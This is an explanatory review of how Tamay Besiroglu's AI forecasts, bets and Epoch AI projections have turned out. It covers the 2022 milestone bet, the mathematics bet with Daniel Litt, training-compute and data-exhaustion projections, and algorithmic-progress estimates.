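# Tamay Besiroglu's AI forecasts, trend projections and bets: how they have turned out

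## Metaculus, public bets and the 2025 timeline forecast

Tamay Besiroglu is a researcher who has worked on forecasting artificial intelligence (AI) since at least 2020. He made forecasts on Metaculus, a website that collects people's probabilities for future events and later scores them. In 2022 he co-founded Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI such as the growth of computing power, and in 2025 he co-founded the company Mechanize. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host who has invested in Mechanize, describes it as a startup dedicated to fully automating work. Besiroglu made most of his forecasts with colleagues, including Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, who share responsibility for them.

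Much of this work concerns training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Each operation is one FLOP. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a rise from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP is three orders of magnitude.

Scoring a forecast requires a date, a clear test of success, and the forecaster's name. A stated probability also helps, since one miss on a 40% forecast proves little. Besiroglu's bets mostly meet these conditions. Some of his best-known remarks about AI timelines lack a date, so nobody can score them yet.

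### Metaculus

In late 2020 Besiroglu announced a Metaculus forecasting contest in the LessWrong post *Launching the Forecasting AI Progress Tournament*. The contest was meant to gather a large set of AI forecasts over several time spans and learn how best to combine them. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) lists $50,000 in prizes, three rounds of about 30 questions each, and an essay contest. The page names six advisers but no question authors, so it doesn't show whether Besiroglu wrote any particular question. It also gives no personal score for him.

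Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned the crowd's forecasts in 2019. Of the 111 questions, 69 had clear answers by June 2023, and Javier Prieto (2023) scored the forecasts on those in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. The crowd had expected too little progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI models can do, and too much growth in computing measures and in numbers of papers. Some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that have little to do with training AI. The crowd's average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on Metaculus. A forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the whole range scores zero. These figures describe groups of 25 to 100 people per question, so they don't measure Besiroglu's own accuracy.

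Besiroglu also checked other people's predictions. One LessWrong author had written that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would trigger projects 100 times larger, "with timelines measured in months". Nine months later Besiroglu, commenting as Tamay, pointed out that no publicised effort had come close to 100 times GPT-3's compute, but added that "measured in months" was too vague for a firm verdict.

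### The April 2022 bet

In April 2022 another LessWrong author gave a probability above 30% that AI systems would become extremely dangerous in only three to seven years. The author urged the leaders of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk, to "pull the short-timelines fire alarm". In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu called the claim strongly overstated and offered to bet up to $1,000 against it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that can do the full range of things people can do.) They named seven milestones and would lose the bet if two or more happened.

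| Milestone | Written test | Position on 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | Above 80% in every subject | Averages well above 80%; labs rarely publish every subject |
| One very large training run | Above 10^30 FLOP, or hardware worth $1 billion at cloud rental prices | Far below 10^30 FLOP; cost unsettled |
| MATH, competition problems for school students | Above 90% with no calculator or code | Met in 2024 |
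| APPS, programming problems | Above 80% at competition level, first attempt, passing every test case | Unclear; labs had moved to newer tests |
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | Gold medal | Met in July 2025 |
| Dishwashing robot | Unloads and stacks at near-human speed, with errors in under 1% of tests | No clear public report with the required error rate |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Under one major mistake per 100,000 miles, counting those a human driver averted | Tesla's crash figures leave out averted mistakes |

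Two people took the bets. Tomás B. bet $500 against their $500 on the 1 January 2026 deadline, and Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against their $500 on the 1 January 2030 deadline.

At stakes of $500 against $500, Barnett and Besiroglu needed a 50% chance of winning to break even. On the 2030 bet they stood to win $1,500 or lose $500, so they needed only a 25% chance. They could therefore think they would probably lose the 2030 bet and still find it worth making. When the bets were agreed, Barnett said his chance of losing that one was above 50%.

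Several LessWrong readers objected that the offer did not contradict the post it answered. Someone who gives 30% to dangerous AI within seven years has no reason to accept a 2030 bet that is worth taking only if the chance of two milestones exceeds 75%. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so a believer in short timelines should give them far more than 30%, and that the even-money bet for 2026 was a direct challenge. Other readers noted that money is worth little to a winner who expects catastrophe. These objections are fair if the bet is treated as a reply to the original author, but they matter less for the forecasting record, because the 2026 bet committed both men to at least even odds that progress would be slow.

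Barnett's confidence fell quickly. When a Google model did far better on MATH than earlier systems, he put their chances of winning at 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030, exactly the break-even points. By then he had downloaded the problems and found many of them simple. The previous best score, 6.9%, had come from a version of GPT-2, which was already old and small.

In a longer retrospective, Barnett judged that he and Besiroglu had made "quite poor predictions" on almost every item. Random guessing earns 25% on MMLU, so 80% was easier to reach than it looked. He estimated that about 80% of the MATH problems needed only routine methods. The APPS tests let some incorrect programs pass. The 100,000 miles in the driving test is less than most people drive in a lifetime. He still thought they had been right about the dishwashing robot. The retrospective gives only Barnett's view, although Besiroglu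 had put his name to the same seven tests.

Barnett's most damaging point was about the training run. Compute for the largest models was already doubling every six months, and he wrote that they would "lose this prediction easily" if that went on for another three and a half years. Those seven doublings would multiply compute by 128, but cost would rise only about 37-fold if computing prices fell by 30% a year, as the bet's rules suggest. A run therefore had to cost about $27 million in mid-2022 for the trend to reach $1 billion by the deadline, or about $8 million if prices stayed flat.

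Stanford University's AI Index for 2024 estimated that Google's PaLM, the largest published language model of early 2022, cost about $12 million to train. Starting from PaLM, the trend leads to roughly $450 million with falling prices and $1.6 billion with flat ones, so "easily" was too strong given what outsiders knew. But OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by August 2022, and the same index estimated its cost at $78 million. Starting from GPT-4, the trend leads to nearly $3 billion even with falling prices, well past the milestone. Seven doublings from any model of 2022 would still fall short of the alternative test of 10^30 FLOP by a factor of hundreds.

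Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded on 23 December 2023. The written terms required neither concession. At the end of 2023, no model had passed 90% on MATH without tools or won an IMO gold, and fewer than two of the bet's conditions had been met.

AI reached the MATH threshold later, when OpenAI reported 94.8% for its o1 model in September 2024. A strict opponent could object that labs by then usually tested on a sample of 500 problems, but scores in 2025 were so close to the maximum that this hardly matters. For the IMO, the offer adopted criteria set out by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, most likely those in his *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Christiano had given an AI gold by 2025 a probability of 8%, and his opponent Eliezer Yudkowsky 16%, so Barnett and Besiroglu were not alone in thinking it unlikely. Google and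 OpenAI both reached gold standard in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that the related prediction market should resolve in Yudkowsky's favour.

That makes two milestones before January 2026, so Barnett and Besiroglu lost the 2026 bet. They also lost the 2030 bet, which used the same list with a later deadline. Their early concessions were correct, and gave up only a small chance of winning. In early 2025, traders on the prediction site Manifold put that chance at 8% in *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. Barnett had remarked there that they might still win if researchers stopped publishing results on the chosen benchmarks. Something like this happened with APPS, but not with enough of the others to help.

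### Betting on distant questions in short steps

Along with the ordinary bets, the two men offered a procedure Besiroglu had recently designed for settling bets about the far future without waiting decades. Two bettors agree on odds for a distant event and sign a contract for a shorter term, which was five years in Besiroglu's original comment and two in the 2022 offer. When the term ends, each bettor reports a current probability to a trusted intermediary, who announces both at the same time. The payout depends on how far the average of the two reports has moved from the odds they first agreed on.

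Suppose two bettors agreed on starting odds of 60%, with one thinking the event more likely than that and the other less likely. Two years later, they report probabilities of 70% and 30%. The average is 50%, ten points below the starting odds, so the bettor who thought the event less likely wins an amount proportional to that drop.

Either bettor could lie to move the average, so Besiroglu proposed making each accept sizeable follow-up bets at the probabilities they report. A false report would then cost money in the next round. When a reader asked, he agreed that bettors should have to take either side of those follow-up bets. If the bettors do not settle, the process repeats until they do or the event is decided. Barnett and Besiroglu announced their two April 2022 bets with only fixed stakes and dates. Under the two-year version, the first report would have been due in April 2024, by which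 time both had given up.

### Mathematics papers and program synthesis

By 2025 Besiroglu was betting on faster AI progress. In March he bet Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, that by March 2030 the best AI models would be able to write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective mathematics journals. Under the terms in Besiroglu's *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (2025), the AI must do the research without detailed mathematical guidance, on at most $100,000 of computing per paper, and Litt is the judge. Litt understood the bet to require a repeatable ability, but added that a single feat as large as an autonomous proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, should also count.

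Litt had given odds of 3:1, so the bet favored Besiroglu if his chance of winning was above 25%. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) includes a February 2026 statement in which Litt wrote that he now expected to lose. In July an AI model helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* quotes Litt as saying that he could not stop laughing. By 10 August he had conceded, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, more than three and a half years before the deadline. Litt was also the judge, so his concession amounts to a ruling, and he made it against his own financial interest.

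Later events have strengthened Besiroglu's side. AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* records that by early December 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's model Claude had posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Litt's clarification requires an autonomous proof, so whether this one alone would satisfy it depends on how much Alpöge guided the work.

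Much less is known about Besiroglu's bet with Mike Knoop over deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, against program synthesis, which searches for a short program that solves a task. Manifold listed a market on the bet in early 2025, with Besiroglu at 87% to win, but the listing includes neither the terms nor an outcome. Knoop's general position is clearer from *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (2024), in which he and Chollet argued that deep learning alone would not beat their reasoning benchmark.

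### The 2025 timeline forecast

In April 2025, a month after the bet with Litt, Patel interviewed Besiroglu and Erdil and asked when they expected a drop-in remote worker, an AI system that can do everything a human remote worker can. Erdil said around 2045. Besiroglu called himself a little more bullish and told Patel to move Erdil's date earlier "by five years or by 20%", which gives 2040, or 2041 if the 20% is taken off the remaining twenty years. But the episode's first chapter is titled "AGI will take another 3 decades", which is ten years longer than Erdil's estimate and about twice as long as Besiroglu's.

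Besiroglu reached his view by counting the broad abilities AI had gained as compute grew. He said the compute behind the largest models had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude over the previous decade or so. In that time AI had gained perhaps three such abilities: complex games such as Go, then sophisticated language, then abstract reasoning with coding and some mathematics. That is about one every three years, or one for every three orders of magnitude of compute. He then listed what an AI remote worker might still need, including coherence over very long tasks, the ability to act independently, and a full grasp of images and other media alongside text.

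At the old rate, three more abilities would take about nine more orders of magnitude of compute. Besiroglu thought that three or four remained before data centres, power supply and chip factories absorbed a sizeable share of world output. That would be enough for one more ability, and the other two would have to come more slowly.

The arithmetic is simple but rests on a very small sample. Counting coding and mathematics separately from abstract reasoning gives a faster rate, and treating independence and long-task coherence as one ability gives a shorter list of missing abilities. Patel argued that independent action might take little extra compute, since turning a language model into a chatbot had taken about 1% more and training it to reason also seemed to take little. Besiroglu answered that these steps look small only because of years of earlier work. A team in 2015 could not have built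 a reasoning model, because it lacked the chips, the data and the pretrained models that the last step depends on. This is a good reply to the claim that the missing abilities are easy in general, but a weaker reason to expect a long wait from 2025, when much of that groundwork already existed.

Patel also cited measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which suggested that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling every seven months. If that continued, models would be doing month-long or even year-long tasks by 2030. Erdil objected that METR's tasks are compact and have clear measures of success, whereas real research involves vague instructions and large bodies of existing code. They disagree about how well skill on tasks like METR's carries over to messier work, and a date of 2040 depends heavily on it carrying over badly.

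When Patel asked what would change their minds, Besiroglu's main example was an AI downloading an arbitrary new game from the online store Steam and finishing it, even though the game came out after the AI's training ended and had no tutorials to learn from. He said this would change his view substantially. The closest test in 2026 was ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small game-like environments whose rules the player has to discover. The strongest models were doing well on it by the end of the year. This related evidence points towards shorter timelines, but the environments are far smaller than a commercial game, and a high score does not meet Besiroglu's test.

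His tests did not include mathematics. He and Erdil expected AI to advance quickly there, arguing that evolution has had little time to make humans good at abstract reasoning, so machines overtake people in it sooner than in older skills such as movement and perception. The results of 2026 fit that expectation, but they fit less well with two other remarks in the interview. Besiroglu said that models were poor at inventing new concepts that move mathematics forward, and Erdil said he had never seen one produce an idea even slightly interesting to a mathematician. Within about twenty months, AI had contributed to the Jacobian counterexample and the Riemann proof. Erdil's remark no longer holds, although the mathematician Timothy Gowers noted in The Next Web that a counterexample is not a new theory.

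Besiroglu's other test was OpenAI's revenue. He said he would update "quite a lot" if it reached something like $500 billion, but not much if it reached $100 billion, which he gave perhaps a 40% chance. At the end of 2026, OpenAI's revenue was below both figures, and very far below $500 billion. He attached no date to the 40% forecast, so low revenue in any particular year cannot count against it.

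## Projections of training compute and of running out of data

In February 2022, Besiroglu co-wrote *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), which found that training compute had been doubling about every six months since 2010. This growth was one of the best reasons to expect fast AI progress, which he bet against two months later. Barnett used the same rate to explain why he and Besiroglu would lose on the milestone about a $1 billion training run.

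### Fitting a line through past models

The team listed 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022, with an estimate of the compute used to train each. Developers often don't disclose this figure, so outsiders usually estimate it in one of two ways. One is to count the arithmetic operations. Training a language model takes about six per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every token of training data (a unit of text, about three quarters of an English word). The other is to multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the fraction of that speed they reached and the length of the training run.

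Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, to allow both kinds of estimate. The model had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. According to Epoch AI, training used 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 72 days, which gives 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP if the chips ran at 40% of their top speed. The two estimates are about 10% apart. Many labs disclose neither the size of a model nor the hardware used to train it, so estimates for their models are much rougher.

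Sevilla and colleagues plotted the logarithm of compute against publication date and calculated doubling times from the slopes of fitted straight lines. Up to 2010, compute doubled every 21.3 months, close to Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. From 2010 to 2022, compute for ordinary systems doubled every 5.7 months. A small group of very large systems, beginning with DeepMind's AlphaGo in late 2015, used at least a hundred times more compute than the rest and doubled more slowly, every 9.9 months.

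The 9.9-month doubling time was the weakest of the three estimates. It came from 16 systems, with a range of 7.7 to 17.1 months. The team had chosen those systems by intuition and then found a statistical cut-off to match. They warned that the slowdown might be noise, and it probably was. In mid-2026 Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of frontier language models, the most advanced of their time, had grown about five times a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. Doubling every 9.9 months means growth of only 2.3 times a year, compared with four times for doubling every six months.

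The six-month figure was also more accurate than the estimates it replaced. In 2018, OpenAI researchers had found a doubling time of 3.4 months, or more than elevenfold growth a year. Another analyst had argued that growth stalled after 2018, with compute taking more than two years to double.

### Projecting the line forward

A line fitted to past training compute doesn't show when growth will slow. Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla addressed this later in 2022 in *Projecting compute trends in Machine Learning*, for Epoch AI. They reasoned that spending on training cannot outgrow the economy for long, so compute must eventually stop doubling every six months and grow at roughly the pace of Moore's law.

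How long the fast trend can last depends on how quickly computing gets cheaper. If costs take 12 years to fall tenfold, it could last about another 8 years. If they take 7 years and specialised chips help moderately, it could last another 12. If they take 4 years and chips help more, it could last another 18. The authors gave these scenarios weights of 75%, 20% and 5%, which were their best guesses.

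They then simulated 10,000 possible futures. For each one, they resampled the historical data to get slightly different growth rates, drew a date for the slowdown, and shifted growth gradually from the fast rate to the slow one. The text says the two rates have equal weight on the slowdown date, but a small error in the published formula gives the fast rate 61%, so growth stays fast a little longer than described.

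The median projection for the largest training run of 2025 was 7.9 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range of 2.1 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26. For 2030 the median was 4.7 × 10^28, with a range of 5 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^29. These projections were meant to be compared with a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who had used six comparisons with biology to estimate the compute needed to train transformative AI. If algorithmic progress is ignored, the projected training runs would pass the lowest of Cotra's six estimates around August 2030 and the median around August 2046, with a range of June 2039 to July 2060 for the second date.

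Besiroglu and his co-authors called these "projections, not predictions" and doubted that they would forecast well, mainly because Moore's law might break down. Errors in the projections are therefore evidence against the method more than against their judgment.

The 2025 figure was about right when that year began, since no known model had yet passed 10^26 FLOP. The first to do so was xAI's Grok-3, which Epoch AI dates to February 2025. Grok 4 followed in July at roughly 5 × 10^26, six times the projected median and more than three times the top of the range. Some of that compute went to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from a score, after pretraining on large amounts of text. Even if reinforcement learning took half, pretraining alone would have exceeded the range, so on these estimates the projection was too low.

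### From GPT-4 to the end of 2026

A simpler check starts from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and which Epoch AI estimates took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Epoch's 2024 report on scaling through 2030 uses a growth rate for training compute of four times a year, which matches the 2022 figure of a doubling every six months. Sevilla and Edu Roldán, writing for Epoch without Besiroglu in May 2024, had estimated four to five times a year.

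| Growth from GPT-4 | July 2025 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 times a year (doubling every 9.9 months) | 1.4 × 10^26 | 4.9 × 10^26 |
| 4 times a year (doubling every 6 months) | 5.0 × 10^26 | 3.9 × 10^27 |
| 5 times a year | 8.4 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^27 |

Growing fourfold a year, the trend reaches Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 in the month xAI released it. The match is partly luck, because either estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, but the six-month doubling held up well until mid-2025. By the end of 2026 the same trend gives a run about eight times the size of Grok 4, and no run that large is publicly known. Labs may have done larger runs without disclosing them, since they usually keep these totals secret for competitive reasons, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report.

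Anthropic broke with that secrecy on 4 December 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) set out how the company's models had improved in pretraining. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, had used less than 10^26 FLOP. That is less than a fifth of Grok 4's estimated total and about a fortieth of the 3.9 × 10^27 in the table. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

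Kaplan was describing most of the company's models, whereas the 2022 projection was about the single largest training run anywhere. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26 FLOP. But he cut his guess for the initial pretraining of a 2027 frontier model from 6 × 10^27 to 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Both figures are an outsider's guesses, but the new one is well below what the four-times-a-year trend gives even for the end of 2026.

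The disclosure also casts doubt on the estimates used for scoring. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing Kaplan's post, that outsiders have long overestimated the compute behind the biggest models. An earlier sign of this was a correction by the writer Ethan Mollick, reproduced by Willison (2025), after Anthropic told Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model. Epoch AI's estimate for that model, 3.4 × 10^25, was much closer. Its central estimate for Claude Opus 4, also from 2025, was 1.5 × 10^26, which looks high if most of the stronger later models stayed under 10^26. Epoch had marked that estimate as speculative and thought 5 × 10^25 possible.

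If the Grok 4 estimate were four times too high, the model would fall just inside the range projected for 2025. The finding that Besiroglu and his co-authors projected too little compute therefore depends heavily on one company's training runs and on outside estimates of the compute they used.

A shortage of chips does not explain why the largest known training run stopped growing. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch's Josh You says companies use a lot of their compute on experiments to find out which training methods work best. Grok 4 was not much better than smaller rivals, despite its size.

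Reinforcement learning has also made the size of the pretraining run a poorer guide to ability. Kaplan compared models by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and by Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, but their index scores were 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than any of them but scored 137, below o1 and o3.

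Sevilla and colleagues treated compute as a measurable proxy for progress in machine learning. That assumption has held up less well than their estimated growth rate, because someone who perfectly predicted the size of the largest training run of 2026 would still have learned little about which lab had the best model.

### Whether scaling can continue through 2030

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a 2024 Epoch report by Besiroglu and six co-authors, examined whether training compute could technically keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It estimated how large a training run each of four possible bottlenecks would allow, and concluded that runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by then. That is about 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4, an increase similar to the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

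| Bottleneck | Largest run by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Electric power at a single campus | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Electric power across many US sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip manufacturing | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data, including images and video | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Unavoidable delays as data passes through the model | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The paper projected that power would be the first limit on training runs. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 megawatts. The paper projected that chips would become four times more efficient, that less precise arithmetic would halve the power needed, and that runs would last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power the run would otherwise need by a factor of 24, so demand would rise only about 200-fold, to roughly 6 gigawatts. All US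 data centres were drawing about 20 gigawatts on average at the time.

If Grok 4 is still the largest run at the end of 2026, training compute must grow about 4.5 times a year to reach 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2030. The largest data centre has been growing about 3.3 times a year, so longer runs or more efficient hardware would have to supply the rest. Longer runs contributed about a third of growth after 2018, but Epoch AI warned that this could end around 2027. In *What will AI look like in 2030?*, published in September 2025 after Besiroglu had left, Epoch AI still judged that scaling was likely to continue through the decade.

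The 2024 report will be hard to score even in 2030. It leaves open whether companies would choose to spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required for a training run of the size it describes, so the absence of such a run would not prove it wrong. It would be much better evidence against the report if a company were willing to pay but could not get enough power.

### Running out of human text

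Larger training runs usually need more text, and the supply of human-written text is limited. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) compared the demand for training data with the supply. Besiroglu co-authored the original paper and its 2024 revision.

Both versions projected demand by extending the past growth of datasets and, separately, by estimating how much data future compute budgets would require. The 2022 version projected that developers would probably exhaust high-quality text, such as books, news articles and scientific papers, before 2026. It projected that low-quality text would run out between 2030 and 2050, and images between 2030 and 2060.

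The 2024 version replaced the two text categories with a single stock of public human text. It estimated that Google's index held about 250 billion pages, with 7,000 bytes of text per page and four bytes per token. That comes to around 440 trillion tokens, or a median of 510 trillion after allowing for uncertainty in each number. The paper then made two adjustments based on research from 2023.

Villalobos and colleagues first adjusted for quality. They counted 10% to 40% of web text as usable after removing duplicates, because other researchers had shown that carefully filtered web text could beat hand-picked collections. They also adjusted for repetition, since a model can learn more from text it has already seen. Experiments had suggested that repetition could make a dataset worth 3 to 15 times its size, but Villalobos and colleagues capped the multiplier at 5 because the highest values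 would require very wasteful training. These adjustments gave an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens. The most urgent date moved later mainly because web text that the 2022 version had counted as low quality could now be used for frontier training.

On the demand side, the largest datasets of 2024 held roughly 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4 times a year. Four more years at that rate gives about 330 trillion, close to the whole stock. The compute-based projection used a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter from DeepMind's Chinchilla study. Because training takes six operations per parameter per token, a run of C operations then calls for

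D = √(20C / 6)

tokens. For C, the authors used Besiroglu's 2022 compute projections, so any error there carries over into the data forecast. They gave the two methods equal weight and got a median exhaustion date of 2028, with a likely range of 2026 to 2032. By then a single run would be using about 5 × 10^28 FLOP.

Many developers use more data than this formula recommends, because a smaller model with extra training is cheaper to run. If they used five times as many tokens per parameter, they would run out of data about a year earlier, when training runs reach 6 × 10^27 FLOP.

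Of the predicted dates for running out of data, only the one given in 2022 for high-quality text has passed. Labs may well have used most of the books and articles they could get, but no public count shows whether they have. Datasets kept growing despite the predicted shortage, as the revised paper already acknowledged. In 2025 Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, and Meta reported about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout, including images. The 2024 trend implied about 24 to 36 trillion for that year, so this part of the forecast did well.

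There is little evidence for 2026, but Kaplan's disclosure helps. By the formula, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 18 trillion tokens, or about 41 trillion with five times as many tokens per parameter. Either figure is at most about a tenth of the effective stock, so most of the year's Claude models were probably far from using up public text.

The largest known run is also only a hundredth of the size at which the 2024 version projected that the text would run out. If training runs grow fourfold a year from the end of 2026, they would reach that size in 2030, or the lower threshold for data-heavy training in late 2028. Unless much larger secret runs exist, the median date of 2028 looks a year or two early, though 2030 is still well within the range.

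The 2022 version warned that running out of text might slow progress unless models learned more from less data or developers found new sources. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues thought developers would probably get around the shortage. They saw the most promise in synthetic data, which AI models generate, especially in mathematics, programming and games, where a computer can check the answers. They were less sure about ordinary language, where checking is harder and models trained repeatedly on their own output can start to produce repetitive and unrealistic text.

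This was one of the better judgements in Besiroglu's co-authored work. Reinforcement learning lets a model produce its own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. Anthropic used it to raise Claude Sonnet's index score from 130 to 140 between versions 3.5 and 3.7, with almost no change in pretraining loss. Pretraining has also continued to improve. Radar Digital reports a METR estimate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025.

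## Estimates of algorithmic progress and the Chinchilla replication

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same performance with less training compute. Besiroglu co-wrote two of the main attempts to measure it, one on image recognition and one on language. Both estimate past rates of progress, so using them as forecasts requires assuming that those rates will continue.

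### Putting the year into a scaling law

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a level of performance and see how little compute later models need to match it. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, had halved every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu showed in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) that the result depends heavily on the level chosen. In their data, the halving time was 7.7 months for 60% accuracy and 0.7 months for 88%. A hard target makes almost all progress look algorithmic, because early models might need enormous amounts of compute to match the best recent ones.

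They instead fitted one formula to all the models at once, with the calendar year as one of the inputs. The formula resembles a scaling law, which predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training data. For language, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used

L = (A / N^α) × e^(−gt) + (B / D^β) × e^(−ht)

Here L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is its number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and t is the number of years since a reference date. The other letters are constants that the authors estimated from the data. The first part of the error shrinks as models grow, and the second shrinks as datasets grow. Both also shrink over time when N and D stay the same, and this decline is the estimate of algorithmic progress.

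The fitted values were α = 0.068, g = 0.004, β = 0.040 and h = 0.036. One year of progress therefore helps as much as multiplying the number of parameters by e^(0.004/0.068), or 1.06, and the number of training tokens by e^(0.036/0.040), or 2.46. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so a year of progress is equivalent to about 2.6 times as much compute, and the compute needed to reach the same performance halves every 8.7 months. Repeating the fit on resampled data gave a median halving time of 8.4 months.

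### The two original estimates

Erdil and Besiroglu used a dataset of 124 models tested on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved every 8.95 months, with a 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.4 months.

They also estimated how much each factor contributed to past improvements. In a formula like theirs, each factor's share depends on the order in which the factors change, so they used Shapley values, a tool from game theory that averages over every possible order. Between pairs of well-known models, better algorithms usually explained 25% to 70% of the gain, more compute 30% to 55%, and more data 10% to 30%. Algorithms mattered most in the early years, explaining 71% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 but only 25% of the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L.

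For language, Ho and colleagues collected usable results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Wikipedia articles and the older Penn Treebank collection. They compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gave the 8.4-month halving time, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The ten best versions together gave a median of 7.8 months and a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. The separate effects of time on model size and on data were not statistically significant, but the combined effect was, so the factors of 1.06 and 2.46 in the example are much less reliable than their product.

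At this pace, better algorithms between 2014 and 2023 were equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute, while actual compute grew about a million-fold. In the Shapley calculation, scaling accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement and algorithms for 5% to 40%. The transformer alone, the 2017 design behind most current language models, was equivalent to about a sevenfold increase in compute, with an interval of 3 to 46. The authors were cautious about the 22,000 figure because nothing in their data showed even a 10,000-fold saving. They measured only pretraining, not later steps such as fine-tuning.

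### Faster estimates, and the effect of scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found faster progress. Their team, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, did not include Besiroglu. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one capability scale. Within three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, capability rose by 0.168 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Among the most capable models, capability at fixed compute rose by 0.297 points a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

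This result depends heavily on the Llama models. The Llama 2 family gives a fourfold saving and the Llama 3.1 family a twentyfold one, and the full range is 1 to 50. A sixfold saving means the compute requirement halves every 4.6 months, which is just inside the interval from the 2024 language paper. The newer estimate also covers more, because benchmark scores include gains from reinforcement learning and the data include the reasoning models that appeared from late 2024. The newer estimate is therefore weak evidence that the earlier rate was too low for its own period.

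The estimate also depends on which models are followed, and rises to ninefold if they are the most efficient instead of the most capable. A LessWrong post, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggested a much higher figure. A commenter objected that the figure came mainly from Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which many people think used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models could match them with much less compute, which made the savings look enormous.

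A more basic problem is that one rate may not fit models of every size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found gains of tens of thousands-fold for developers whose models kept growing with the frontier, but for small models it found that algorithms had improved at a pace much closer to that of hardware. The 2024 language paper had already reported that following DeepMind's 2022 advice on balancing model size against data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 for a model the size of GPT-2 and by a factor of four for one the size of PaLM.

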